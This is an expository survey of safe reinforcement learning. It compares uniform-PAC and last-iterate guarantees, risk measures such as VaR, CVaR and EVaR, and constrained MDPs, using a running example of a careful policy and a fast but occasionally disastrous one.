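Dann and colleagues built an algorithm, UBEV, to show that uniform-PAC is achievable. For each state, action and time step, it records the average reward and how often each next state followed. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it gives each action the highest value that is plausible given the data, which is the sum of the estimated reward, the estimated value of what follows and a bonus for uncertainty. It follows the highest-valued actions for one episode, updates its records and plans again.

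As long as its confidence bounds hold, UBEV never underestimates the value of the best policy. So if it picks a policy with a large gap, it must be greatly overestimating that policy, which can happen only if the policy visits parts of the task where the bounds are still wide. Using the policy narrows those bounds, so UBEV can make only a limited number of errors of any given size.

Bounds that hold forever are hard to find. A margin of error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of tries, is reliable at any one moment, but over an endless run the average will eventually fall outside it, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Many algorithms with regret bounds solve this with a margin of √(log k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far. This margin serves as the bonus for trying an action, and it causes the endless errors. When the learner stops using an action, n stays fixed while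 k keeps rising, so the bonus grows until the learner tries the action again.

UBEV's bonus contains n but not k. Apart from factors for the remaining length of the episode, it is

√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. (For very small n, the double logarithm is set to zero.) The double logarithm grows just fast enough for the bounds to hold at every n at once, with total failure probability δ. It also grows extremely slowly. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the expression above the line rises only from 16.0 at a thousand tries to 17.4 at a million, while the bonus drops from 0.126 to 0.004.

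The resulting theorem limits N(ε), for all ε at once, to the order of

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S)

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the maximum return in this example is 10. For policies with a gap of more than 5, half of that maximum, the first factor is 20,000 and the second is 10, so the theorem allows roughly 200,000 such episodes before constants and logarithms. The constants in the proof raise the figure above 100 million. UBEV could therefore use such policies in every episode of a 100,000-episode run without violating its guarantee.

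Later algorithms have better bounds. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, for finding a policy within ε of the best, which comes to 2,000 episodes in the same example. Dann and colleagues prove that for small ε no PAC guarantee can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

In practice, algorithms usually do much better than these limits. Dann and colleagues tested UBEV on randomly generated tasks with up to 200 states, and it learned much faster than a rival that differed essentially only in its bonus. The theoretical settings for three older algorithms were so conservative that, even with only 5 states, the algorithms would not have changed their policies once in 10 million episodes. Dann and colleagues had to shorten these algorithms' waiting periods by a factor of a thousand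 or a million.

### The timing of bad episodes

Uniform-PAC limits how many bad episodes occur, but not when. A learner can behave well for ten million episodes and then use a terrible policy, as long as its total number of bad episodes stays within the limit. Liu and colleagues object that in a clinical trial, patients should get better treatment as the data accumulate. ULI therefore sets the largest permitted gap for each episode according to the episode's number.

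This condition is stronger because once F(k, δ) falls below ε, no later episode can have a gap above ε, so N(ε) is at most the number of episodes before that point. Liu and colleagues show that F can shrink no faster than about 1/√k, since a faster rate would bring regret below its known lower bound.

Algorithms that eliminate options reach this rate. Successive elimination, for example, tries all the options in turn and keeps a confidence interval for each one's average. When one option's interval falls entirely below another's, the algorithm permanently drops the worse option. Any option that survives for long must be close to the best.

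Suppose the learner has two options, "fast" and "reckless", and δ = 0.05. If "fast" has no early disaster, their confidence intervals separate after 23 tries of each. By then, "reckless" has caused 23 disasters, and the learner never uses it again.

By comparison, UCB, the standard optimistic algorithm, always picks the option with the highest average plus bonus. With the bonus that Liu and colleagues analyse, it uses reckless about 26 times in the first 100,000 episodes and about 32 times in the first million. The total is nearly the same, but UCB never stops using reckless, because its bonus contains the logarithm of the episode number. It therefore cannot have a ULI guarantee that shrinks to zero.

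Removing that logarithm helps but isn't enough. The algorithm lil'UCB uses a bonus much like UBEV's and is close to optimal by the uniform-PAC standard, but Liu and colleagues prove that its worst gap can still shrink as slowly as k^(−1/4). In their example, two options give fixed rewards. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and δ is 0.05, their formulas imply that lil'UCB uses the worse option between about 660 and 1,400 times, the last time after more than 145,000 episodes.

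The delay arises because the worse option's bonus shrinks with each use until it is only slightly larger than the difference of 0.1. The learner chooses the worse option for the last time only after the better option's bonus has shrunk below that small excess, which takes a very large number of episodes. For a difference of 0.5, the proven minimum delay is only about 180 episodes, but the last bad episode can come far later if the worse option's bonus happens to end up just above the difference.

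*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) explains that last-iterate convergence is generally harder to achieve than low regret because it requires a good strategy in every round, not just most rounds. Adding a little random exploration to the best-looking strategy converges too slowly. The learner has to limit its exploration to actions that still look plausibly good, as an elimination algorithm does.

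### What a limit on every episode costs

ULI's bound on early episodes is very loose. For successive elimination with two options and δ = 0.05, the bound Liu and colleagues prove stays above 1 for roughly the first 490 episodes, so it rules out nothing during that time. After 100,000 episodes it falls to about 0.09, which is ten times careful's gap.

The conflict with expected regret also remains, because every algorithm with a shrinking ULI guarantee is uniform-PAC. An elimination algorithm that drops the best option by mistake cannot bring it back.

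Tasks with many steps are much harder. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for them starts with a list of every deterministic policy and removes the bad ones. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the list has 5^100 entries, which is too many for anyone to run the algorithm. Its bound falls below half of the maximum return only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, while UBEV's guarantee allows 200,000 bad episodes.

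The way it explores is also worrying. To estimate every remaining policy accurately, it ignores rewards for long periods and picks whichever policy leads to the least familiar parts of the task. In an environment with traps, those may be the parts it should avoid.

A similar slowdown occurs in game theory. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies zero-sum games in which players learn independently and see only their own rewards. The error of a player's average strategy can shrink like T^(−1/2) over T rounds, but the error of the current strategy can shrink no faster than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategy and at least 100 million for the current one.

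### Larger tasks and certificates

The theory is nearly complete for tasks small enough to list every state. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) surveys the results since 2018 and regards the SAH³/ε² rate as settled. Most open problems concern larger tasks, where the learner has to generalise to states it hasn't seen.

Without some assumption about structure, no algorithm can then learn efficiently in the worst case, a classical result presented in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. He et al. assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. Their algorithm sorts past observations into levels by how informative they were. Each level holds a finite amount of data, so its confidence bound doesn't need the logarithm of the episode number. This gives the first uniform-PAC guarantee for such tasks, with a limit of order d³H⁵/ε².

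If the assumed structure is only approximately right, the guarantee weakens. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a uniform-PAC bound for a class of tasks with deterministic transitions, but the bound counts only errors above a threshold that depends on how inaccurate the model is. Smaller errors can continue forever. Steier warns that designers can rarely verify one of the standard assumptions, and that an algorithm with the wrong model can come to assign high confidence to a bad policy.

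*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that before each episode the algorithm should output bounds on the gap and expected return of the policy it is about to use. This gives some protection, because a doctor could refuse to go ahead if the certificate wasn't good enough. That would stop a learner from trying an obviously uncertain treatment, which none of the four criteria does. But a well-trained learner would certify fast with a gap near 0 and an expected return near 0.999, and those figures wouldn't alarm the doctor.

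### How the criteria score careful and fast

When a disaster is worth 0 and p = 0.001, the fast policy has a gap of zero, so a learner that uses it from the start makes no errors and meets every ULI bound. That learner also causes about one disaster per thousand episodes for as long as it runs.

The careful policy is the one that fails the test, because its gap of 0.009 counts as an error for every smaller ε. A learner that stays with it will eventually violate any uniform-PAC bound, and any uniform last-iterate (ULI) bound that shrinks to zero.

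Successive elimination takes about 800,000 tries of each policy to tell apart two averages that differ by 0.009. In a run of 100,000 episodes, it therefore alternates between the careful policy and the fast policy throughout, with an average of 50 disasters. After about 1.6 million episodes, it drops the careful policy for good, and the rate of disaster doubles.

Dann and colleagues equate severe complications with large gaps in their medical example, which hides this problem. A drug that cures almost everyone but kills one patient in a thousand may be the best treatment available. If so, its gap is zero and none of the deaths count as errors.

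A designer could combine counting with a penalty. If L is 19, each use of fast is an error of 0.01, or only 0.0005 after rescaling. Successive elimination would need about 350 million tries of each policy to detect this error, causing about 350,000 disasters. An algorithm that exploits the low variance of fast would need far fewer tries, but standard confidence bounds would still require roughly 100,000 or more, and so about 100 disasters or more. Either algorithm would drop fast only because the designer had set L high enough.

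The table sets the four criteria against the four routes to a disaster.

| Route to a disaster | High-probability regret | PAC | Uniform-PAC | ULI |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Bad policies during learning | Limits their total cost, but they can recur forever | Limits the number above one size | Limits the number of every size | Also rules out severe ones late in the run |
| Bad luck under an approved policy | Open | Open | Open | Open |
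| The guarantee fails (probability δ) | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The model or reward is wrong | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The allowance of bad episodes grows slowly as the failure probability δ is reduced, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the 10-state example, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises UBEV's allowance by about a quarter. No choice of δ or ε makes the guarantee count bad luck, because the expected return averages over luck before any episodes are counted. To make fast's disasters count, a designer would have to replace the expected return in the gap with a measure that responds to the worst episodes.

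## Weighting the worst episodes: value-at-risk, CVaR and coherent risk measures

Every criterion so far has depended on expected returns. A risk measure is any rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number, and it can give the bad episodes more weight. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger in a self-driving car would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average.

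Scoring the car by its worst possible trip is no better, because a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would never drive. Majumdar and Pavone want an objective between the average and the worst case. They accept that a designer can make an average-cost objective more cautious by changing the costs, but warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking" and can make a robot behave irrationally. With a risk measure, the designer can leave the costs in their natural units and set the degree of caution separately, for example by judging a policy on its worst 5% of episodes.

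Some people seem to give extra weight to bad outcomes even when little is at stake. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a simple learning task. For about 40% of them, a model that emphasised bad outcomes fitted better than a model based on averages. This evidence about people's habits doesn't settle what a machine should maximise.

### Five measures

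Let Z be the return of one episode and α the fraction of worst episodes that the designer cares about.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that fraction:

VaR(Z) = the largest z for which P(Z < z) ≤ α

If we sort 1,000 episodes from worst to best, VaR at 5% is roughly the return of the 50th. The 49 episodes below it could be slightly worse or ruinous without changing the figure. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robots. The first incurs a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second incurs a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The second robot ranks better by VaR at 30%, because 1.99 is less than 2.

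Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which banks call expected shortfall, is the average return over the worst fraction α. For smoothly varying returns, this is the average of everything below VaR. For lumpy returns like those of fast, the worst 5% of episodes may include all the disasters and some of the good episodes. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, covers both cases:

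CVaR(Z) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − Z, 0)] / α }

Here z is a target return, and the second term charges for falling short of it, at 1/α times the average shortfall. Raising the target by a small amount gains that amount but adds P(Z < z)/α times as much to the charge. It is therefore worth raising z until the chance of falling short reaches α, which happens at VaR, so the calculation finds both measures together. For fast, the best target is 1 as long as p is below α. The average shortfall is then p, and

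CVaR(fast) = 1 − p/α

When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected return. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

Entropic risk uses an aversion parameter β instead of a fraction:

ERM(Z) = −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βZ)]

The exponential gives low returns more weight, and a larger β strengthens this effect, so the measure moves from close to the expected return when β is small to close to the worst case when β is very large. Ranking policies by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by the expected value of the utility function −exp(−βZ), so the measure is consistent with expected utility theory.

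Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) brings back the fraction α by searching over β:

EVaR(Z) = the highest value, over all β > 0, of ERM(Z) + (ln α)/β

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) introduced entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) as the tightest bound on VaR and CVaR that follows from Chernoff's inequality, which limits the probability of extreme outcomes. For returns, EVaR is therefore never higher than CVaR at the same α, which is never higher than VaR.

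The worst case is the lowest return with positive probability. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes it as arguably the most risk-averse measure, because it depends on nothing else in the distribution.

### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called any measure with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone explain these properties through an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the losses. In the table, X and Y are uncertain monetary losses and ρ(X) is the deposit for X.

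| Axiom | Condition | What it means for the deposit |
|--|--|--|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A certain extra cost of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bX) = b × ρ(X) for b ≥ 0 | Switching from dollars to cents changes only the units |
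| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |

CVaR, EVaR, the expected loss and the worst case satisfy all four. Some popular alternatives don't, including the average cost plus its variance, which many roboticists have used. Majumdar and Pavone apply this measure to a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and a rival whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The rival's cost is never lower, but it varies less, so the rival gets the better score (3.44 against 3.75), which violates monotonicity.

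Entropic risk violates positive homogeneity. In the running example with p = 0.001 and β = 3, fast scores 0.994 and ranks above careful. If the designer doubles every return without changing β, fast scores 1.89 and careful 1.98, so the ranking reverses even though only the units have changed.

VaR violates subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have a 4% chance of a crash costing $1 million, and the crashes are independent. An agency using VaR at 5% would ask for no deposit for either robot alone, because each has less than a 5% chance of crashing. But the chance that at least one crashes is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the agency would demand $1 million for the pair. A developer could make a fleet look free of risk by having the agency certify the robots one at a time.

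With CVaR at 5%, the agency would ask for a deposit of $800,000 for each robot separately, or about $1.03 million for the pair. The worst 5% of outcomes for the pair consist of a 0.16% chance of two crashes and a 4.84% chance of one. Because the robots seldom crash together, the joint deposit is well below the $1.6 million total of the separate deposits.

The axioms suit financial losses better than catastrophes. Under positive homogeneity, a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as risky. That is doubtful if the larger loss would bankrupt the company or kill everyone who could respond to it. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, blame this axiom when limits based on coherent risk measures fail to restrain traders who seek out tail risk. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity has a clear meaning for low-level control, where a humanoid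 robot can't separate keeping its torso upright from steadying its gaze.

### The worst distribution in a set

Every coherent measure has a second description, which Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, use to derive learning algorithms for the whole class. Suppose an opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes, within limits that the designer fixes in advance. The coherent score of a policy is its expected return after the opponent has done the most damage possible:

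score(Z) = min over Q in U of E_Q[Z]

U is the set of distributions the opponent can choose from. The opponent can't change the distribution at all under the expected return, but under the worst-case measure it can move all the probability onto the worst outcome that was possible under the original distribution.

For CVaR, the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, so it raises the probabilities of the worst outcomes to that limit and takes the added probability from the best ones. At α = 5% the multiplier is 20, so a disaster with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of 20 in a million.

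EVaR limits the total distortion instead. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the condition as KL(Q‖P) ≤ −ln α, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the distribution Q departs from the original P. For fast, if the opponent raises the probability of disaster from p to q, the condition is

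q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ −ln α

At α = 5%, the right-hand side is about 3.0. If p is one in a million, the opponent can raise q to about 0.26, a 260,000-fold increase. The first term is then about 3.2 and the second about −0.2. EVaR allows such a large increase because the multiplier q/p enters only through its logarithm.

The dual form shows that these measures can be useful even to someone who cares only about averages, because they guard against possible errors in the estimated probabilities. In the earlier example, fast had a p of 0.001 in testing but 0.02 in use, which cut its expected return to 0.98. CVaR at 5% gives the same 0.98 from the test data alone, because it allows for the true p being up to twenty times the estimate.

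But the opponent can only reweight outcomes that the model includes. If the model gives a type of disaster zero probability, CVaR, EVaR and the worst-case measure all give it no weight. They also don't penalize breaking the vase if the designer left it out of the reward function.

### Scores for careful and fast

The careful policy always returns 0.99, so it scores 0.99 on every measure. The table shows the fast policy's scores, and the last column gives the disaster probability below which the fast policy is better.

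| Measure | Fast at p = 1 in 1,000 | Fast at p = 1 in a million | Fast is better when p is below |
|--|--|--|--|
| Expected return | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1% |
| VaR, α = 5% | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 0.995 | 0.999995 | 0.2% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0.98 | 0.99998 | 0.05% |
| Entropic risk, β = 3 | 0.994 | 0.99999 | 0.16% |
| Entropic risk, β = 4 | 0.987 | 0.99999 | 0.08% |
| EVaR, α = 5% | 0.47 | 0.74 | about 3 × 10^(−133) |
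| Worst case | 0 | 0 | Never |

VaR at 5% is more permissive than the plain average, so a designer who switched from averages to VaR for safety would have made things worse. At p = 4%, fast has an expected return of 0.96, below careful's 0.99, but VaR still gives it a perfect score.

CVaR behaves much more sensibly, though its ranking depends heavily on α. At p = 0.001, it ranks careful above fast at α = 5%, ties them at 10%, and ranks fast higher at 20%. Even at α = 5%, it ranks fast higher for any p below 0.0005, which is an average of fewer than 50 disasters per 100,000 episodes. At p = 0.001, entropic risk switches from fast to careful when β reaches about 3.6. The axioms do not specify which α or β to use.

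*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) recommends EVaR partly because it closely approximates VaR and CVaR at the same level. The approximation is fair for bell-shaped returns, where at 5% the three measures lie about 1.6, 2.1 and 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, but it is badly wrong for a rare disaster. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, fast scores almost exactly 1 under both VaR and CVaR at 5%, but 0.74 under EVaR. An α of 5% therefore means very little unless the measure is specified, since EVaR accepts fast at this p only when α is above roughly 92%, whereas CVaR accepts it at any α above 0.01%.

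Scoring policies by their worst case rules out the fast policy at any p above zero, but this protects against catastrophe only while some policy carries no risk at all. If the careful policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, it would score 0, the same as the reckless policy, which crashes every time. Nearly all real policies carry some small risk, so worst-case scores would usually give the designer no way to choose between them.

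CVaR has a milder version of this problem. Once p exceeds α, the worst fraction consists entirely of disasters, so making disasters more frequent doesn't change the score. At α = 5%, an operation that kills 6% of patients gets the same score as one that kills 60%.

### A new price for disaster

In this example, using CVaR is equivalent to setting a penalty L. With the penalty, the average return of fast is 1 − p(1 + L). Without the penalty, its CVaR is 1 − p/α. These are equal for every p up to α if L = 1/α − 1, so a designer who chooses CVaR at 5% has in effect set a penalty of 19, perhaps without realising it. At 20%, the penalty is only 4.

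*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) suggests that policies that maximise CVaR should be less prone to catastrophe than policies that maximise the average. This is right, but the strength of the guarantee depends on α. If no return can exceed 1 and a disaster returns 0, a policy with a CVaR of at least 0.99 has a disaster probability of at most 0.01 × α. A lifetime budget of 1% over 100,000 episodes requires a disaster probability of about one in 10 million per episode, so the designer would need an α of 0.00001 to enforce it. This corresponds to a penalty of 99,999, the same as in the pricing view.

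A designer can also combine the two devices. If a disaster returns −9,999 and α is 5%, fast is better only when p is below 5 in 100 million, which keeps the lifetime risk below 0.5%. Their effects multiply, but neither rules out a disaster whose probability is low enough.

Even under EVaR, a large enough gain in return can outweigh a small risk of disaster. In the example, fast gains only 0.01 over careful, so it ranks below careful at any probability of disaster that could matter in practice. If careful returned 0.7 instead of 0.99, fast would rank higher under EVaR at 5% when p = one in a million, and the lifetime risk of disaster would be 9.5%.

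Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms to the four that define coherent risk measures. Law invariance requires policies with the same distribution of returns to get the same score. Comonotone additivity gives no credit for diversifying across losses that always rise and fall together. Any measure that meets all six axioms is a weighted mix of CVaRs at different levels, and the mix can include the plain average and the worst case.

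One possible objective gives 99% weight to the average return and 1% to the worst case. The careful policy still scores 0.99, and the fast policy scores 0.99 × (1 − p), so careful wins whenever p is above zero. Unlike the pure worst case, this mix can also rank risky policies, because a smaller p gives a higher score. However, whether it rejects the fast policy depends on how much more that policy returns when no disaster occurs. Even a tiny chance of disaster lowers the fast policy's score by about 0.01, but a large enough gain can outweigh this. If careful returned 0.98, the mix would prefer fast for any p up to about 1%.

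Unless the measure counts only the worst case, a designer who uses it is still trading disasters against ordinary gains, though with more weight on the disasters. That may be what a bank or a delivery company wants, but it is a poor fit for a catastrophe that nobody would accept for any gain.

### One episode or a whole run

The table above applies each measure to the return of a single episode. Applying the same measure to the total return over the whole run can be far more lenient, even though most of the danger comes from repetition.

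| What CVaR at 5% measures | Fast is better when p is below | Result at that p over 100,000 episodes |
|--|--|--|
| Return of one episode | 1 in 2,000 | 50 expected disasters |
| Total return, with a reset after each disaster | About 1 in 107 | About 940 expected disasters |
| Total return, if the first disaster makes every later episode return 0 | About 1 in 100 million | A 0.1% chance of a disaster |

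With resets, good and bad luck mostly cancel over a long run. At p = 0.001, the average run has 100 disasters, and the worst 5% of runs average about 121. Those runs still return about 99,879 in total, more than the careful policy's 99,000. CVaR over the whole run is therefore close to the ordinary average, and maximizing it selects a policy that maximizing the CVaR of a single episode would rule out.

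If the first disaster is final, later episodes can't offset it. The learner loses about half the run on average when it crashes, and CVaR at 5% multiplies that expected loss by 20. This lowers the threshold to one in 100 million, compared with one in 5 million for the plain average over the same run. All three rows use the same measure at the same level. They differ in whether the model of the task includes the irreversibility, which changes the threshold by a factor of nearly a million.

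For tasks without episodes, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of a single step after the system has settled into its long-run pattern, rather than to the accumulated cost, as other work does. This resembles the first row of the table because it controls how bad the typical bad step is but lets the number of bad steps grow with time. It would also fail in a world with a permanent trap, because every policy with a positive chance of falling in at each step would eventually do so, and all of these policies would have the same long-run cost.

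### Whole returns and single steps

Episodes usually have many steps, so the designer can also choose between a static and a nested risk measure. A static measure is applied once, at the start, to the distribution of the whole episode's return. A nested measure is applied at every step, working backwards from the last. It replaces the last step's uncertain return with its CVaR, adds the reward from the step before, takes the CVaR again, and continues to the start.

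Suppose fast ends in disaster only if three safeguards fail one after another, each with a 10% chance once the one before it has failed. The overall p is still 0.001. At α = 20%, static CVaR multiplies this overall probability by 5, so fast scores 0.995 as before and beats careful. Nested CVaR multiplies each 10% chance by 5, making it 50%, so the disaster gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Fast then scores 0.875, which is below careful.

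At α = 10%, nested CVaR would treat each failure as certain and give fast a score of 0. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would not raise the score. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan give a similar example where a nested measure at α = 10% makes an agent take a certain loss of 4 to avoid a remote chance of losing 5.

Nested risk measures can be less cautious than static ones. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider an agent that has a 5% chance of dying at each step and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the end. At α = 10%, nested CVaR treats each 5% risk of dying as 50%, so a two-step journey is worth 0.25. Static CVaR adds up the risk over the whole journey before selecting the worst 10% of outcomes. The agent dies on 9.75% of two-step journeys, which is nearly all of that 10%, so the journey is worth 0.025. With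 three steps, the static value is 0 and the nested value is 0.125.

Nested CVaR increases the probability weight on each failure in a sequence, so it heavily penalizes disasters that require several things to go wrong. Static CVaR instead compares the total probability of a fatal outcome during the episode with a single tail probability α, so it heavily penalizes dangers that the agent must face repeatedly.

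Su and colleagues object that nested measures are hard to interpret because their value depends in a complex and unpredictable way on the order in which rewards arrive. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with identical distributions of returns that have the same static CVaR but different nested CVaRs. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge the difficulty but recommend nesting for tasks with many steps, because static measures can make an agent abandon its own plans.

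*Two steps to risk sensitivity* has a small example of this, with α = 10%. The agent starts at A, with a 90% chance of getting a return of 2 and a 10% chance of reaching B. At B, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. Evaluated from A, the outcomes at B are the worst 10%, so the CVaR is the average return at B. The gamble averages 0.7, so the agent plans to take it. But if the agent reaches B and applies CVaR at 10% afresh, the gamble is worth −2, and the agent prefers the certain 0.

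An agent can stick to its original plan by adjusting α as it goes. In this example, it would raise α from 10% to 100% on reaching B, making it risk-neutral there. This adjustment can make an agent less safe by leading it to take more risk after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent crossing a grid above a lava pit, where it was twice as likely to slip down when moving towards the goal as when retreating. With a starting α of 18%, the agent that stuck to its plan kept moving towards the goal even in the row next to the lava. An agent that began in that row with the same starting α would have retreated. The first agent had slipped down through bad luck, and its position was already among the worst outcomes it had considered at the start, so it accepted more risk to improve their average.

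In the same grid, an agent that reapplied CVaR at every step set out for the goal and turned back when it slipped. The agent with the nested measure gave up at the start. All three used the same α, so an engineer who knew only "CVaR at 18%" could not predict how any of them would behave near the pit.

Entropic risk avoids this conflict, because applying it step by step gives the same answer as applying it once to the whole return. According to *RASR* (2022), it is the only convex measure that depends solely on the distribution of returns and is also consistent over time. (Convexity, a weaker condition than coherence, requires only that the risk of a mix of two positions never exceed the weighted average of their separate risks.) But entropic risk depends on the units of the return except when β is zero or infinite, so the expected return and the worst case are the only options that are also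 coherent.

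## Forbidding catastrophe: constraints, survival probability and asking for help

Apart from the worst-case measure, every objective discussed so far accepts some chance of disaster if the gain is large enough. A designer who thinks no gain is large enough can instead rank avoiding catastrophe above return, so that return matters only for choosing among policies that avoid catastrophe.

This ranking conflicts with the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, under which a person accepts a small enough chance of any outcome in exchange for some gain. Taken literally, the ranking would also forbid nearly everything, because almost any action carries a tiny risk of catastrophe. Most of the proposals below relax it, either by allowing a small amount of risk or by requiring only that the learner be about as safe as a trusted mentor.

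### Training against catastrophes that haven't happened

*Learning with Catastrophes* sets out the strict version as a learning problem. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can ask an oracle, such as a quality analyst, to label any transcript as catastrophic or not. The transcripts can be invented, so training can start before the agent has acted in the real world. Once deployed, the agent can't consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the whole attempt has failed.

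Christiano scores a learner on its probability of catastrophic failure and on its total reward if no catastrophe happens, without trading one off against the other. The learner should do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited use of the oracle, developers could "harden" any competent learner. Before each real episode, they would run it in every possible environment. If a run ended in catastrophe, they would add its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and repeat the runs. The process must end, because the number of added transcripts is at most the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes.

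Hardening doesn't depend on how often a disaster happens. A learner that relies on experience may need a million episodes to encounter a one-in-a-million crash, but hardening's search can find one without waiting for it to occur, because it covers everything that could happen. However, the search is too large to carry out. An episode of 20 steps with 10 possible observations at each step has 10^20 possible observation sequences.

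Christiano therefore suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the environment and earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. The agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed a fixed number of times. Christiano doubts that this can work on its own. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, proposes sampling inputs from a guess about which ones are dangerous. If the guess gives enough weight to the truly dangerous inputs, the number of trials depends on the quality of the guess, not on how rare catastrophes are. The post concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find.

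All of this assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is impossible if the environment can do anything and the oracle looks only at outcomes, because some environment will produce the bad outcome regardless of what the agent does. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the oracle also sees the agent's actions, and should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation we could expect it to handle. Shah answered that the post should then say that the oracle needs to be able to assign blame in this way. This would also narrow the aim to avoiding catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen.

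In the running example, the result depends on how the oracle judges a crash under fast. If it counts choosing fast as a catastrophically bad decision, hardening will train the learner to stop choosing it at any p above zero. If it attributes the crash to bad luck, the learner can keep choosing fast indefinitely and cause 100 disasters in 100,000 episodes without failing by Christiano's standard.

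### Limits on cost and limits on probability

Most technical work on forbidding catastrophe uses constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a task with many steps, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a budget ξ:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ ξ

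*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of the constraint. Three types matter most here.

| Constraint | What each policy must satisfy | What it permits |
|--|--|--|
| Expected cost | The average cost of an episode is at most ξ | Disasters, if they are rare enough to keep the average low |
| Joint chance | The probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode is at most ξ | Disasters at a rate of up to ξ |
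| Almost sure | With probability 1, the cost stays within its limit | No disasters, if the limit excludes them |

An almost-sure constraint rules out fast whenever p is above zero. But it fails in much the same way as the worst-case measure when every policy carries some risk, because then no policy satisfies it.

Researchers often use expected cost as a stand-in for the probability of disaster, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a danger zone. One policy has a 1% chance of spending ten steps there, and another has a 10% chance of spending one step there. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, but the second is ten times as likely to enter the zone.

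The two quantities are equal if the cost is a yes/no flag that the agent can trigger only once per episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this device. A disaster sends the agent to a state that costs 1, which it can visit at most once, so the expected total cost is exactly the probability of disaster. (With discounting, later disasters count for less.)

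If the cost counts unsafe steps, the expected count is never lower than the probability of at least one. Limiting the expected count therefore limits that probability too, though the limit may be stricter than necessary. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a well-chosen cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the probabilistic one, although the two aren't equivalent. A cost that mixes disasters with ordinary wear gives less protection, because a policy that reduces wear can risk more disasters without exceeding the limit.

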